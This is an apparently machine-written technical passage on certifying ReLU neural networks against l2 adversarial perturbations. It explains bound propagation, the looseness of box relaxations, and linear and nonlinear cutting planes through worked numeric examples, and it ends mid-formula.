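# Nonlinear cutting planes for certifying neural networks against l2 adversaries

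## What does it mean to certify a network against an l2 adversary?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. The most studied requirement is robustness to small changes in the input. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly should keep that label when someone alters the pixels slightly. Networks often fail at this, and ordinary optimisation methods easily find adversarial examples, which are misclassified inputs close to correctly classified ones. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. An l2 adversary is an imagined opponent who chooses the alteration, with its size measured by Euclidean distance. Exact proofs are impractical for most large networks, so verifiers solve an easier problem that may fail to certify a robust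 input but never certifies a non-robust one. Nonlinear cutting planes are curved constraints that make this easier problem a closer approximation of the exact one.

### The verification problem

A ReLU classifier passes its input x through alternating linear and nonlinear steps. Layer k forms the pre-activations

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, with a⁽⁰⁾ = x,

and then applies the rectified linear unit, a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾) = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾), to each coordinate separately. The last layer skips the ReLU and yields one score per class, f(x). The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

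Take a correctly classified input x₀ and a radius ρ. Two sets of allowed inputs dominate the literature:

- the l2 ball, {x : ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ρ}
- the l∞ box, {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ρ for every coordinate i}

The l∞ box limits the change to each pixel separately, while the l2 ball limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels. A large change to one pixel in the ball therefore leaves less room to change the others.

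Suppose i is the correct class. For a wrong class j, the margin is fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x), which one can write as cᵀf(x) with a weight of +1 on class i and −1 on class j. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, pose certification as one minimisation for each wrong class:

minimise cᵀf(x) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ρ.

With ten classes, there are nine minimisations, one for each incorrect class. If all nine minima are positive, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, so the ball contains no adversarial example.

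The kinks in the ReLUs make the margin a non-convex function of x, and finding its exact minimum is NP-complete in general. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours on a single input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

Adversarial changes are measured by Euclidean length partly by tradition, since the first work on adversarial examples used small l1, l2 and l∞ norms. Another reason is that an l2 ball of latent variables can describe realistic changes to an image. Few real changes to a photograph resemble small, independent noise on each pixel. A change of lighting, for example, alters thousands of pixels together, and may alter them a lot. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020)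 represent such changes with a generative model, a network that takes an image and a vector of latent variables and outputs an altered image. They train it on pairs of original and altered images. The allowed alterations are then all the images it produces as the latent vector ranges over an l2 ball. They learned such sets for rotations and other simple distortions of handwritten digits, for common image corruptions, and for lighting changes in real scenes.

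With such a generator in front of the classifier, certification still means proving that a margin stays positive over a Euclidean ball, but the ball now lies in the latent space. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this shift towards latent-space changes as a reason why l2 verification is becoming more pressing. The proof covers only what the generator can produce, so if the generator cannot produce a certain kind of shadow, the proof does not cover that shadow. When a proof fails, a counterexample lets the user see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out.

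### Lower bounds and failed attacks

A network can be certified without computing the minimum margin exactly, because a positive lower bound proves that the minimum is positive too. The usual way to get a lower bound is a relaxation, which enlarges the set of points over which one minimises until the problem becomes easy. The enlarged set still contains every true execution of the network, so its minimum is at or below the true one. A negative bound is inconclusive, since the true minimum may also be negative, or the bound may be negative only because the enlarged set includes points that no real input produces.

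A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite yes or no. An incomplete verifier sometimes has to return "unknown". The scoring of the annual verification competition reflects how much worse the field considers unsoundness than incompleteness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong result lost 150.

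Attacks try to disprove robustness by finding an adversarial example, a point in the ball where the margin is negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a point in the ball, takes a step to lower the margin, moves back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. Failing to find an adversarial example this way does not prove robustness, because the margin is nonconvex and PGD can stop at a local minimum while a lower one exists elsewhere in the ball.

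The standard measure of a verifier is verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given radius. No sound verifier can certify an input for which PGD has found an adversarial example, so the share of inputs that survive PGD is an upper limit on verified accuracy. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. A wide gap may mean a loose verifier or a weak attack, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

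### The triangle relaxation

All the trouble comes from the ReLUs, so that is where the relaxation goes. Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's pre-activation z stays in an interval [l, u] for every allowed input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and a = 0. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has the kink inside its interval. For such a neuron the triangle relaxation replaces the equation a = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

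a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the interval. Narrower intervals give smaller triangles, so much of a verifier's quality depends on how tightly it bounds the hidden neurons.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns certification over a box into a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to solve these relaxations exactly for l∞ perturbations. The exact solutions barely improved on a fast approximate method. The smallest perturbation with which PGD changed the answer was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius they could certify. Some of that gap may exist because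 PGD missed smaller perturbations that also change the answer, but the experiment suggests that better solvers for the same triangles will not close it. Further progress needs either a split into cases or constraints that involve several neurons at once. Such constraints are called cuts, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, added linear cuts to fast verifiers.

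### Bound propagation, step by step

Linear programs are too slow for networks with tens of thousands of neurons, particularly when the verifier must also solve two per neuron to get the intervals. Bound propagation avoids solving them by keeping only one line below each ReLU and one above. It then needs little more than matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors. The standard version is CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, which works as follows.

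1. Find an interval [l, u] for every pre-activation. In the first layer this is exact: z = wᵀx + b ranges over wᵀx₀ + b ± ρ‖w‖₂. For a deeper neuron, treat that neuron as the network's output and run the remaining steps on the layers before it, once for its minimum and once for its maximum.
2. Bound each unstable ReLU by two lines, αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number between 0 and 1.
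3. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations and work backwards. Where an activation has a positive weight, put its lower line in its place. Where the weight is negative, put in the upper line. Either replacement can only lower the sum. The result is linear in z, hence linear in the activations one layer down, and the same replacement applies again until only x remains. What comes out is a slope g and an offset h such that the margin is at least gᵀx + h for every allowed input.
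4. Minimise gᵀx + h over the ball. The worst move goes straight against g, for the full length ρ, so the minimum is gᵀx₀ + h − ρ‖g‖₂. Over a box the last term would be ρ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

Even in 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

### One small network in numbers

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

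z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and z₂ = 4x₁ − 3x₂.

The correct class scores a₁ + 8.2 and the only wrong class scores a₂, so the margin is a₁ − a₂ + 8.2. Let x₀ = (1, 0) and ρ = 1. At the centre x₀, z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 4, so the margin is 7.2.

Both weight vectors have length 5, so z₁ lies in [−2, 8] and z₂ in [−1, 9]. Both neurons are unstable. The activation a₁ has a positive weight in the margin and gets its lower line, αz₁. The activation a₂ has a negative weight and gets its upper line, 9(z₂ + 1)/10 = 0.9z₂ + 0.9. Substituting these lines, and then the definitions of z₁ and z₂, gives

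margin ≥ αz₁ − 0.9z₂ + 7.3 = (3α − 3.6)x₁ + (4α + 2.7)x₂ + 7.3.

Choosing α = 1 gives the slope g = (−0.6, 6.7), of length about 6.73, and the bound is −0.6 − 6.73 + 7.3 = −0.03. Choosing α = 0 gives the slope (−3.6, 2.7), of length 4.5, and the bound is −3.6 − 4.5 + 7.3 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Yet the network is robust. The two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so as x ranges over the ball, (z₁, z₂) ranges over a disc of radius 5 around (3, 4). The margin is smallest at (0, 8), on the edge of that disc, where it equals 0 − 8 + 8.2 = 0.2. The corresponding input is (1.28, −0.96), at distance 1 from x₀.

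### Adjustable slopes and case splits

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the α that gives the best one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as α-CROWN. It gives each unstable neuron its own α and uses gradient steps to adjust the slopes and raise the bound. Stopping the search early can give a looser bound, but the bound is still valid. In the small network the best value is α = 0.675. The slope becomes (−1.575, 5.4), of length 5.625, and the bound rises to −1.575 − 5.625 + 7.3 = 0.1, which is a certificate. This is the best bound the two triangles allow. In general, with the intervals fixed, the best slopes recover the optimum of the triangle relaxation. In deeper networks α-CROWN can do better than a linear program with fixed intervals, because tuning the slopes in early layers also tightens the intervals of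 later neurons and so shrinks their triangles.

Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, separates the inputs that switch it on from those that switch it off, and bounds the margin in each case. The lower of the two bounds holds for the whole ball. Within each case the chosen ReLU is exactly linear. If the bound is still negative, the verifier splits another neuron, which can produce up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons. In the small network, splitting the second neuron recovers the exact minimum. When z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is a₁ + 8.2, which is at least 8.2. When z₂ ≥ 0, a₂ = z₂ replaces the upper line, and α = 0.75 gives a bound of exactly 0.2.

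Splitting the first neuron instead gives a worse bound than α-CROWN alone, because plain bound propagation changes the neuron's line but ignores the condition that defines each case. In the "on" case a₁ = z₁, which forces the slope to 1 and, with the old interval for z₂, takes the bound back to −0.03. In the "off" case a₁ = 0 and the bound falls to −0.8. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restores the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the "on" case z₁ ≥ 0, so subtracting βz₁ can only lower the expression, and the bound stays valid. With β = 0.325 it returns to 0.1. In the "off" case, adding βz₁ with β = 0.675 also gives 0.1. The multipliers also make the method complete. Repeated splits can require a combination of neuron states that no input produces. Plain propagation cannot detect this, but with multipliers the bound for such an empty case grows without limit, so the verifier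 can discard it. Under a time limit some cases remain open and the verifier may have to return "unknown", but the lowest bound found so far is still valid.

The tool that combines these methods, α,β-CROWN, took first place at VNN-COMP 2025 and has a strong record on boxes. On CNN-A-Adv, an image classifier trained against attacks, Wang and colleagues verified 44.0% of test images against l∞ changes of 2/255 per pixel value, close to the PGD upper bound of 50.0%. In the 2026 work on affine images, β-CROWN was run on the same network with an l2 ball of radius 32/255 and a limit of 150 seconds per case. The PGD upper bound was higher there, at 63.5%, but β-CROWN verified 12.5% of images and plain α-CROWN 0.5%. The calculation uses the ball for the first layer's intervals and again in the final minimisation, but every step in between uses one interval per neuron, and together these intervals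 describe a box.

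## Why do linear relaxations lose the round shape of an l2 ball?

Bound propagation loses the ball's shape at one step, where the verifier replaces each ReLU by a line.

### The steps that lose nothing

The last step, which minimises gᵀx + h over the ball, is exact. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length at most ρ lowers gᵀx by at most ρ‖g‖₂, and the perturbation −ρg/‖g‖₂ lowers it by exactly that much.

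Zhang and colleagues gave the general version for any lp ball with p ≥ 1. The largest drop is then ρ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l∞ norm is the l1 norm, which is why the formula for a box contains ρ‖g‖₁.

The first-layer intervals, w·x₀ + b ± ρ‖w‖₂, are exact because some input in the ball reaches each end. The weight matrices of later layers add no error of their own. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying control systems that contain neural networks, notes that linear relaxations are exact at affine layers and inexact only at the nonlinearities.

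### How the box gets in

Each first-layer interval is exact on its own, but a list of intervals leaves out which values can occur together. To push one neuron to the top of its interval, an input must move the full radius in the direction of that neuron's weights. It cannot also push another neuron to either end of its interval unless the two neurons' weights lie along the same line.

The ReLU lines don't account for the ball's round shape because the verifier chooses each neuron's lines to hold on that neuron's whole interval. When it adds the lines up, the resulting inequality holds for every combination of values from the intervals, which is the whole box, including its corners.

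In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the pre-activations fill a disc of radius 5 around (3, 4). The intervals [−2, 8] and [−1, 9] form the square around that disc. The square's corner (−2, 9) is outside the disc, about 7.07 from the centre, and the margin there would be 0 − 9 + 8.2 = −0.8, while the true minimum is 0.2. The best α-CROWN bound, 0.1, is higher than −0.8 because the last step minimises over the ball, but lower than 0.2 because the linear bounds on the activations had to hold over the whole square.

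In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 10 times as far for 100 neurons. The factor is smaller when the set is stretched. In their 2026 work on affine images, Chiu and colleagues give it as ‖d‖₂/‖d‖∞ for an axis-aligned ellipsoid with half-lengths d₁, …, dₙ. This is 10 for 100 equal half-lengths, but only about 1.4 if one half-length is 10 and the other 99 are 1.

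### A worked example

A network with one ReLU per input shows the size of the loss. Take the unit ball around the origin in n dimensions and minimise

−Σ ReLU(xᵢ).

The true minimum is −√n, reached when every xᵢ equals 1/√n. Negative coordinates contribute nothing, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the positive ones sum to at most √n anywhere in the ball.

Bound propagation starts from the interval [−1, 1] for each neuron. Every activation has a negative weight in the objective, so each one gets its upper line, (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding them gives

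−Σ ReLU(xᵢ) ≥ −½ Σ xᵢ − n/2.

Every entry of the slope g is −½, and the offset h is −n/2. Since ‖g‖₂ = √n/2, minimising over the ball gives the bound −(n + √n)/2. Tuning α cannot improve this bound, because α appears only in the lower lines, which the calculation does not use.

| n | True minimum | Box-based bound | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.414 | −1.707 | 0.293 | 1.21 |
| 100 | −10 | −55 | 45 | 5.5 |
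| 10,000 | −100 | −5,050 | 4,950 | 50.5 |

All of the error comes from the offset. For the same slope, the largest valid offset is the minimum of −½ Σ|xᵢ|, because −ReLU(x) + x/2 = −|x|/2. That minimum is −n/2 on the box, reached at the corners, but only −√n/2 on the ball, so the box offset is too low by a factor of √n. With the ball offset, the whole bound would be −√n/2 − √n/2 = −√n, which is exact. The actual bound is loose by the smaller factor (1 + √n)/2, because half of the correct answer comes from the last step, which introduces no error.

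The whole bound can also be loose by a factor of √n. This happens when the objective is −Σ|xᵢ|, which takes two ReLUs per input, one for xᵢ and one for −xᵢ. The slopes of the two upper lines cancel, so the last step minimises a constant. The resulting bound is −n, while the true minimum is −√n.

For certification, the gap matters more than the ratio. Suppose the margin is 20 − Σ ReLU(xᵢ) with n = 100. Its true minimum over the unit ball is 10, so the network is robust there, but the box-based bound is −35. Bound propagation can certify the network only at radii below about 0.36, although the network is robust at any radius below 2.

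These are worst cases, in which every neuron is equally important and centred on its kink. For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball around the origin, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu et al.) shows that the box-based offset is −ρ times the l1 norm of the negative part of g, while the ball would allow the l2 norm instead. The ratio of those norms reaches √n only when all n entries of g are negative and equal in size. If just one entry is negative, the ratio is 1 and the box-based offset is no looser.

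### The chain of inequalities

*SDP-CROWN* locates the loss in general terms. Call a pair (g, h) valid on a set if cᵀf(x) ≥ gᵀx + h at every x in that set. Let B be the ball and let Q be the box around it. Then

min over B of cᵀf(x)

= the best bound from any pair valid on B

≥ the best bound from any pair valid on Q

≥ the best bound from the pairs g(α), h(α) that bound propagation can build.

In each of the last three lines, "bound" means the minimum of gᵀx + h over the ball B.

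The equality in the second line holds because we can take g = 0 and let h be the true minimum, but finding that h in practice means solving the original problem. The first inequality comes from replacing the ball with the box. A pair valid on the box is also valid on the ball inside it, but many pairs valid on the ball fail at the corners of the box, so the verifier cannot use them. The second inequality accounts for any loss from bound propagation searching only the pairs that its ReLU lines can produce.

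In the worked example with n = 100, the four values are −10, −10, −55 and −55. No pair of lines valid on the box beats the pair that bound propagation builds here, so a wider search for such lines would gain nothing.

### Why the best relaxation for a box is not the best for a ball

Salman and colleagues proved a limit on what convex relaxations can achieve when they work one layer at a time. Given an interval for every pre-activation, these relaxations replace the equation a = ReLU(z) with convex constraints on z and a. Both CROWN and the linear program built from triangles are relaxations of this kind, as are several methods that use multipliers.

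One of their results is that when z ranges over a box, relaxing all of a layer's neurons jointly is no tighter than relaxing each one separately. The smallest convex set that contains the graph of the entire layer is the product of the individual neurons' triangles, because fixing one pre-activation in a box places no restriction on the others.

Salman and colleagues' other main result is that attaching multipliers to the equations of the original non-convex problem gives the same best bound as relaxing the ReLUs first and then attaching multipliers to the constraints. With the intervals fixed, no method in this family can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

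The limit on what the triangle relaxation can prove depends on the network. For a small handwritten-digit classifier trained against attacks, with l∞ changes of up to 0.1, an exact solver with a time limit placed the true error under attack between 16.25% and 34.37%. The triangle relaxation, solved exactly, could prove only that the error was at most 61.59%, and a fast approximate method gave an upper bound of 71.34%. For a network of the same design trained to make such relaxations tight, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24%, and the true error was 14.45%. The allowed set in these tests was a box, which linear constraints describe exactly, so none of this looseness comes from replacing a ball.

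The theorems allow any convex set of inputs, so the barrier applies to l2 adversaries too. But "tightest" here means tightest for pre-activations that range over a box, which adds a further loss for a ball. The first-layer pre-activations of a ball fill an ellipsoid, and the smallest convex set containing the layer's graph over that ellipsoid can be much smaller than the combined triangles. Salman and colleagues list the box domain as a source of looseness because it can discard correlations between neurons.

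In the worked example with n = 100, solving the triangle relaxation exactly while keeping x in the ball still gives −55, at the point where every xᵢ equals 0.1. The true activations there are 0.1 each and sum to 10. The relaxation permits 0.55 each, because the upper line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) has height 0.55 at 0.1. That height is the average of the activations at x = 1 and x = −1, with weights of 55% and 45%. For a single neuron this average is valid, since both values of x occur in the ball. But reaching 0.55 in all 100 neurons at once would require averaging points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. These points are corners of the box, at distance 10 from the center, so they lie outside the ball. Excluding this combination of activations requires a constraint that involves the neurons jointly.

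The 2026 work on affine images distinguishes geometric loss, which comes from replacing the true set of pre-activations with a larger one, from functional loss, which comes from using linear bounds that are not tight on the larger set. For a single layer and a box, α-CROWN has no functional loss, because some choice of α makes the minimum of its linear bound over the box equal the true minimum there. Chiu and colleagues therefore attribute its looseness on such a layer to the box. An experiment in the *SDP-CROWN* study is consistent with this explanation. Even with the ball as its input constraint, an exact triangle solver verified only 9% of images on a small digit classifier, against a PGD upper bound of 54%.

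Some methods get past the barrier without using the ball. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The resulting constraints involve all of a neuron's inputs instead of its pre-activation alone, and for some points they lower the largest allowed activation by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. The method may need exponentially many inequalities, but it can find a violated one in linear time. However, the inputs still range over a box. In the worked example each neuron has only one input, so the new constraints reduce to the triangle and the bound stays at −55.

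Relaxing neurons jointly also has limits. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied the tightest possible convex relaxation of each layer over inputs bounded by flat faces, such as boxes, and proved that its error can be arbitrarily large in deeper networks. In their example, a hidden layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never the midpoint (1, 1), which any convex set containing both points must include. The later layers compute |a₁ − 1| + |a₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1, but the relaxation includes (1, 1), so its lower bound is at most 0. A verifier that kept the exact shape of a ball in the first layer could have the same problem in later layers.

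### Why the loss grows with the radius

If every neuron is stable throughout the ball, the network is linear there and bound propagation is exact. The loss begins when a neuron becomes unstable. For an interval with midpoint m and half-width r > |m|, the upper line crosses z = 0 at the height

(r² − m²)/(2r).

This height is zero when the interval just touches the kink. It rises as the interval widens and approaches r/2 when r is large. In the first layer r = ρ‖w‖₂, so a larger radius makes more neurons unstable and raises the upper line of every neuron that was already unstable. Each unstable neuron with a negative weight adds its height, times the size of that weight, to the error in the offset. The lower line passes through the origin and so adds no offset, but it also introduces error because it has the same slope over the negative and positive parts of the interval.

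Moving the ball in the worked example makes the growth explicit. Let the centre have every coordinate equal to m ≥ 0 and let the radius be ρ. While ρ ≤ m, all neurons are stable and the bound is exact. Beyond that, the gap between the true minimum and the bound is

(ρ − m)(n − √n)/2.

With n = 100 and m = 1, the true minimum falls from −110 at radius 1 to −120 at radius 2, while the bound falls from −110 to −165. All 100 neurons become unstable at the same radius here because they share the same m. In a trained network they become unstable at different radii, so the gap opens more gradually and grows faster as more neurons become unstable.

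Depth makes this worse, because loose bounds in one layer widen the intervals of the next, and wider intervals raise the upper lines of the ReLU relaxations. A small network in the *SDP-CROWN* paper shows the effect of the intervals alone. The network computes −|x₁ − x₂|, whose true minimum over a unit ball around (1, 1) is −√2. Treating the two inputs as independent intervals [0, 2] lets x₁ − x₂ range over [−2, 2], which gives a final bound of −2. Computing the range over the ball gives [−√2, √2], and with these intervals the ordinary ReLU lines give the exact answer. CROWN's backward pass would find the narrower intervals here, since both neurons of the first layer are always active. When early neurons are unstable, it cannot recover the range exactly.

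Trained networks show the same pattern. Chiu and colleagues averaged the offsets over 90 margins, nine wrong classes for each of ten images. On two convolutional classifiers of small colour photographs, the offset from α-CROWN dropped steeply as the radius grew, while an offset computed for the ball fell much more slowly. In their later comparison, the methods gave similar margin bounds at small radii, but α-CROWN's bounds deteriorated much faster at larger radii.

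Branch and bound can recover some of the lost tightness, but a larger radius makes more neurons unstable, so there are more to split within the same time limit.

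## What is a nonlinear cutting plane?

Branch and bound removes impossible combinations of activations by splitting neurons one at a time. A verifier can also rule out these combinations directly, by adding constraints that the network's activations always satisfy. Optimisation researchers call such constraints cutting planes, or cuts.

### Cuts in integer programming

An integer program asks for the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints. A solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program whose optimum often has fractional values. Ralph Gomory introduced the technique of adding linear inequalities, called cuts, that every whole-number solution satisfies and the fractional optimum violates. For example, suppose p and q are nonnegative whole numbers with 2p + 2q ≤ 3, and we want to maximize p + q. The linear program gives a maximum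 of 1.5, but p + q must be a whole number, so we can add the cut p + q ≤ 1. The boundary of this cut is a line (a plane or hyperplane when there are more variables) that cuts the fractional optimum off from the whole-number solutions.

Verification takes the same form once each unstable ReLU has an indicator δ, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For a pre-activation z in [l, u], the constraints are

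a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 0 turns the neuron off by forcing a = 0, and setting δ = 1 turns it on by forcing a = z. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on z and a reduce to the triangle relaxation. In the unit-ball example with 100 neurons, the relaxation's activations of 0.55 correspond to δ = 0.55 for each neuron.

### When is a cut valid?

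A cut is valid if every true execution of the network satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues write a cut as

Σₖ (pₖᵀz⁽ᵏ⁾ + qₖᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ + rₖᵀδ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ d,

where the sum can include neurons from any of the hidden layers. A valid cut can raise the relaxation's minimum but never above the true minimum, so the verifier stays sound. An invalid constraint might remove the very input that fools the network.

Validity depends on the set of allowed inputs. In the unit-ball example, aᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) is never larger in size than xᵢ, so ‖a‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, it follows that

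Σaᵢ ≤ √n.

This cut is valid on the ball but not on the box around it, where all the activations can equal 1 and sum to n. A solver given only the box therefore cannot derive it.

Some methods use a weaker standard. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases that branch and bound has already verified. Suppose the verifier has proved the margin positive whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. BICCOS then adds δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1, which removes every execution with both neurons off. Some of those executions may be real, so the new minimum can exceed the true one. The certificate still holds because all the removed executions have positive margins.

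*Progressive Bound Strengthening via Doubly Nonnegative Cutting Planes for Nonconvex Quadratic Programs* (Qu, Sun and Xu, 2025) applies the same idea to a different class of problems. Its cuts may remove a feasible point only if the objective there is at least a chosen reference value. The true minimum is then at least the smaller of the reference value and the lower bound on the objective over the remaining points.

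### Four meanings of "nonlinear"

The phrase "nonlinear cutting plane" can refer to four different things, one of which is a linear inequality. In the *SDP-CROWN* paper, Chiu and colleagues describe GCP-CROWN (Zhang and colleagues) and BICCOS (Zhou and colleagues) as adding nonlinear cutting planes to capture the shape of l2 adversaries. But both methods define their cuts as linear inequalities, and the nonlinearity is in the problem that produces the cuts. Both can take cuts from an external integer-programming solver, and in their experiments Chiu and colleagues added the ball constraint to the problem they gave that solver. The solver could then, in principle, find inequalities like Σaᵢ ≤ √n. In their 2026 work on affine images, Chiu and colleagues cite the same two methods and call the cuts just "cutting planes".

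In integer programming with curved constraints, a nonlinear cut usually means a convex quadratic inequality or a second-order cone constraint. Such cuts often come from a choice between two cases, like a ReLU being on or off. Kılınç-Karzan and Yıldız (2014), in *Two-Term Disjunctions on the Second-Order Cone*, start from the strongest linear inequalities that hold in both cases and combine them into convex inequalities, which may be curved. They also identify when a single such inequality describes the smallest convex set containing both cases. For an ellipsoid, *Intersection Cuts for Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2013) finds that some choices between two cases lead to a nonlinear cut and others to simple linear ones.

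A single neuron is enough to show a curved cut at work. Let x range over the unit disc and let a = ReLU(x₁). Since 2a − x₁ = |x₁|, every execution satisfies

(2a − x₁)² + x₂² ≤ 1.

At x = (0, 1), the top of the disc, the triangle relaxation allows any activation from 0 to 0.5, while the curved cut allows only the correct value, 0.

Lifting gives the phrase another meaning. Let a new variable X₁₂ stand for the product x₁x₂. Inside the unit ball 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both nonnegative, so their product is too, and multiplying out gives

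X₁₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1.

This inequality is linear in the lifted variables and quadratic in the original ones. Qu and colleagues describe inequalities of this type, called McCormick inequalities, as a classical way to tighten relaxations of quadratic problems. On its own, the inequality does not restrict x₁ and x₂, because X₁₂ can be as large as necessary. It helps only when combined with other constraints on the products, such as requiring the matrix of products to be positive semidefinite.

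Finally, a cut can be nonconvex. A ReLU always satisfies a(a − z) ≤ 0, because either a = 0 or a = z. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this inequality leaves only the exact ReLU graph. Adding it for every neuron therefore restores the original hard problem, unless the verifier relaxes the products again. Chiu and colleagues mention earlier work that used nonconvex cuts to tighten semidefinite relaxations.

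The least confusing convention is to call a cut nonlinear only if it is not a linear inequality in the network's variables x, z, a and δ. Under this convention, the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are linear, even when a solver derives them from the l2 ball.

### Closing the gap in the unit-ball example

With equal weights, a single linear cut is enough to make the lower bound equal the true minimum. The objective is −Σaᵢ, so the cut Σaᵢ ≤ √n gives a lower bound of −√n. For n = 100, the cut raises the bound from −55 to −10.

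Unequal weights show where this cut falls short. Take n = 2 and minimise −2a₁ − a₂.

1. With triangles only, each activation is at most (xᵢ + 1)/2. Substituting these upper lines gives −x₁ − x₂/2 − 1.5, whose minimum over the ball is −√1.25 − 1.5 = −2.618. The relaxation reaches it at a = (0.947, 0.724).
2. Those activations sum to 1.671, which violates a₁ + a₂ ≤ √2. With that cut, 2a₁ + a₂ = a₁ + (a₁ + a₂) ≤ 1 + √2, so the bound rises to −2.414. The relaxation reaches it at a = (1, 0.414), with x = (1, 0).
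3. That point has length 1.082, so it violates ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1. With the quadratic cut, Cauchy–Schwarz gives 2a₁ + a₂ ≤ √5‖a‖₂ ≤ √5, and the bound rises to −√5 = −2.236. The input x = (2, 1)/√5 attains this value, so the bound is exact.

| Constraints | −Σaᵢ, n = 100 | −2a₁ − a₂, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | −55 | −2.618 |
| Triangles and Σaᵢ ≤ √n | −10 | −2.414 |
| Triangles and ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1 | −10 | −2.236 |
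| True minimum | −10 | −2.236 |

The quadratic cut is exact here for any weights on the activations, because as x ranges over the unit ball, the activations fill exactly the set where a ≥ 0 and ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1, and this set is convex.

But a curved cut isn't always stronger than a linear one. In the variant with objective −Σ|xᵢ|, each input feeds two neurons, aᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) and bᵢ = ReLU(−xᵢ). The valid cut Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) ≤ 1 raises the bound from −100 to −14.1 for n = 100, while the true minimum is −10. The gap remains because the relaxation lets aᵢ and bᵢ both be positive. The linear cut Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ √n is exact for this objective. So is the quadratic cut Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² ≤ 1, which is valid because one of aᵢ and bᵢ is always zero.

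### Could enough linear cuts replace the curved one?

For a single known objective, the right linear cut gives the same bound as the curved constraint. In the two-neuron example, that cut is 2a₁ + a₂ ≤ √5, the tangent to the circle at the true solution. The curved constraint is equivalent to imposing all such tangent cuts at once.

When the right tangent isn't known in advance, a solver can add tangents one at a time, as *Extended Formulations in Mixed Integer Conic Quadratic Programming* (Vielma, Dunning and colleagues, 2015) describes. The solver solves the relaxation and, if the solution â lies outside the ball, adds the tangent (â/‖â‖₂)ᵀa ≤ 1 and solves again. Starting from the triangle solution above, the first tangent raises the bound from −2.618 to −2.338, and the second to −2.265.

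In high dimensions, describing the ball accurately in every direction takes a vast number of tangents. The mathematician Keith Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, considers a polytope that contains the unit ball and fits inside a ball of radius d. He proves that it needs at least

e^(n/(2d²))

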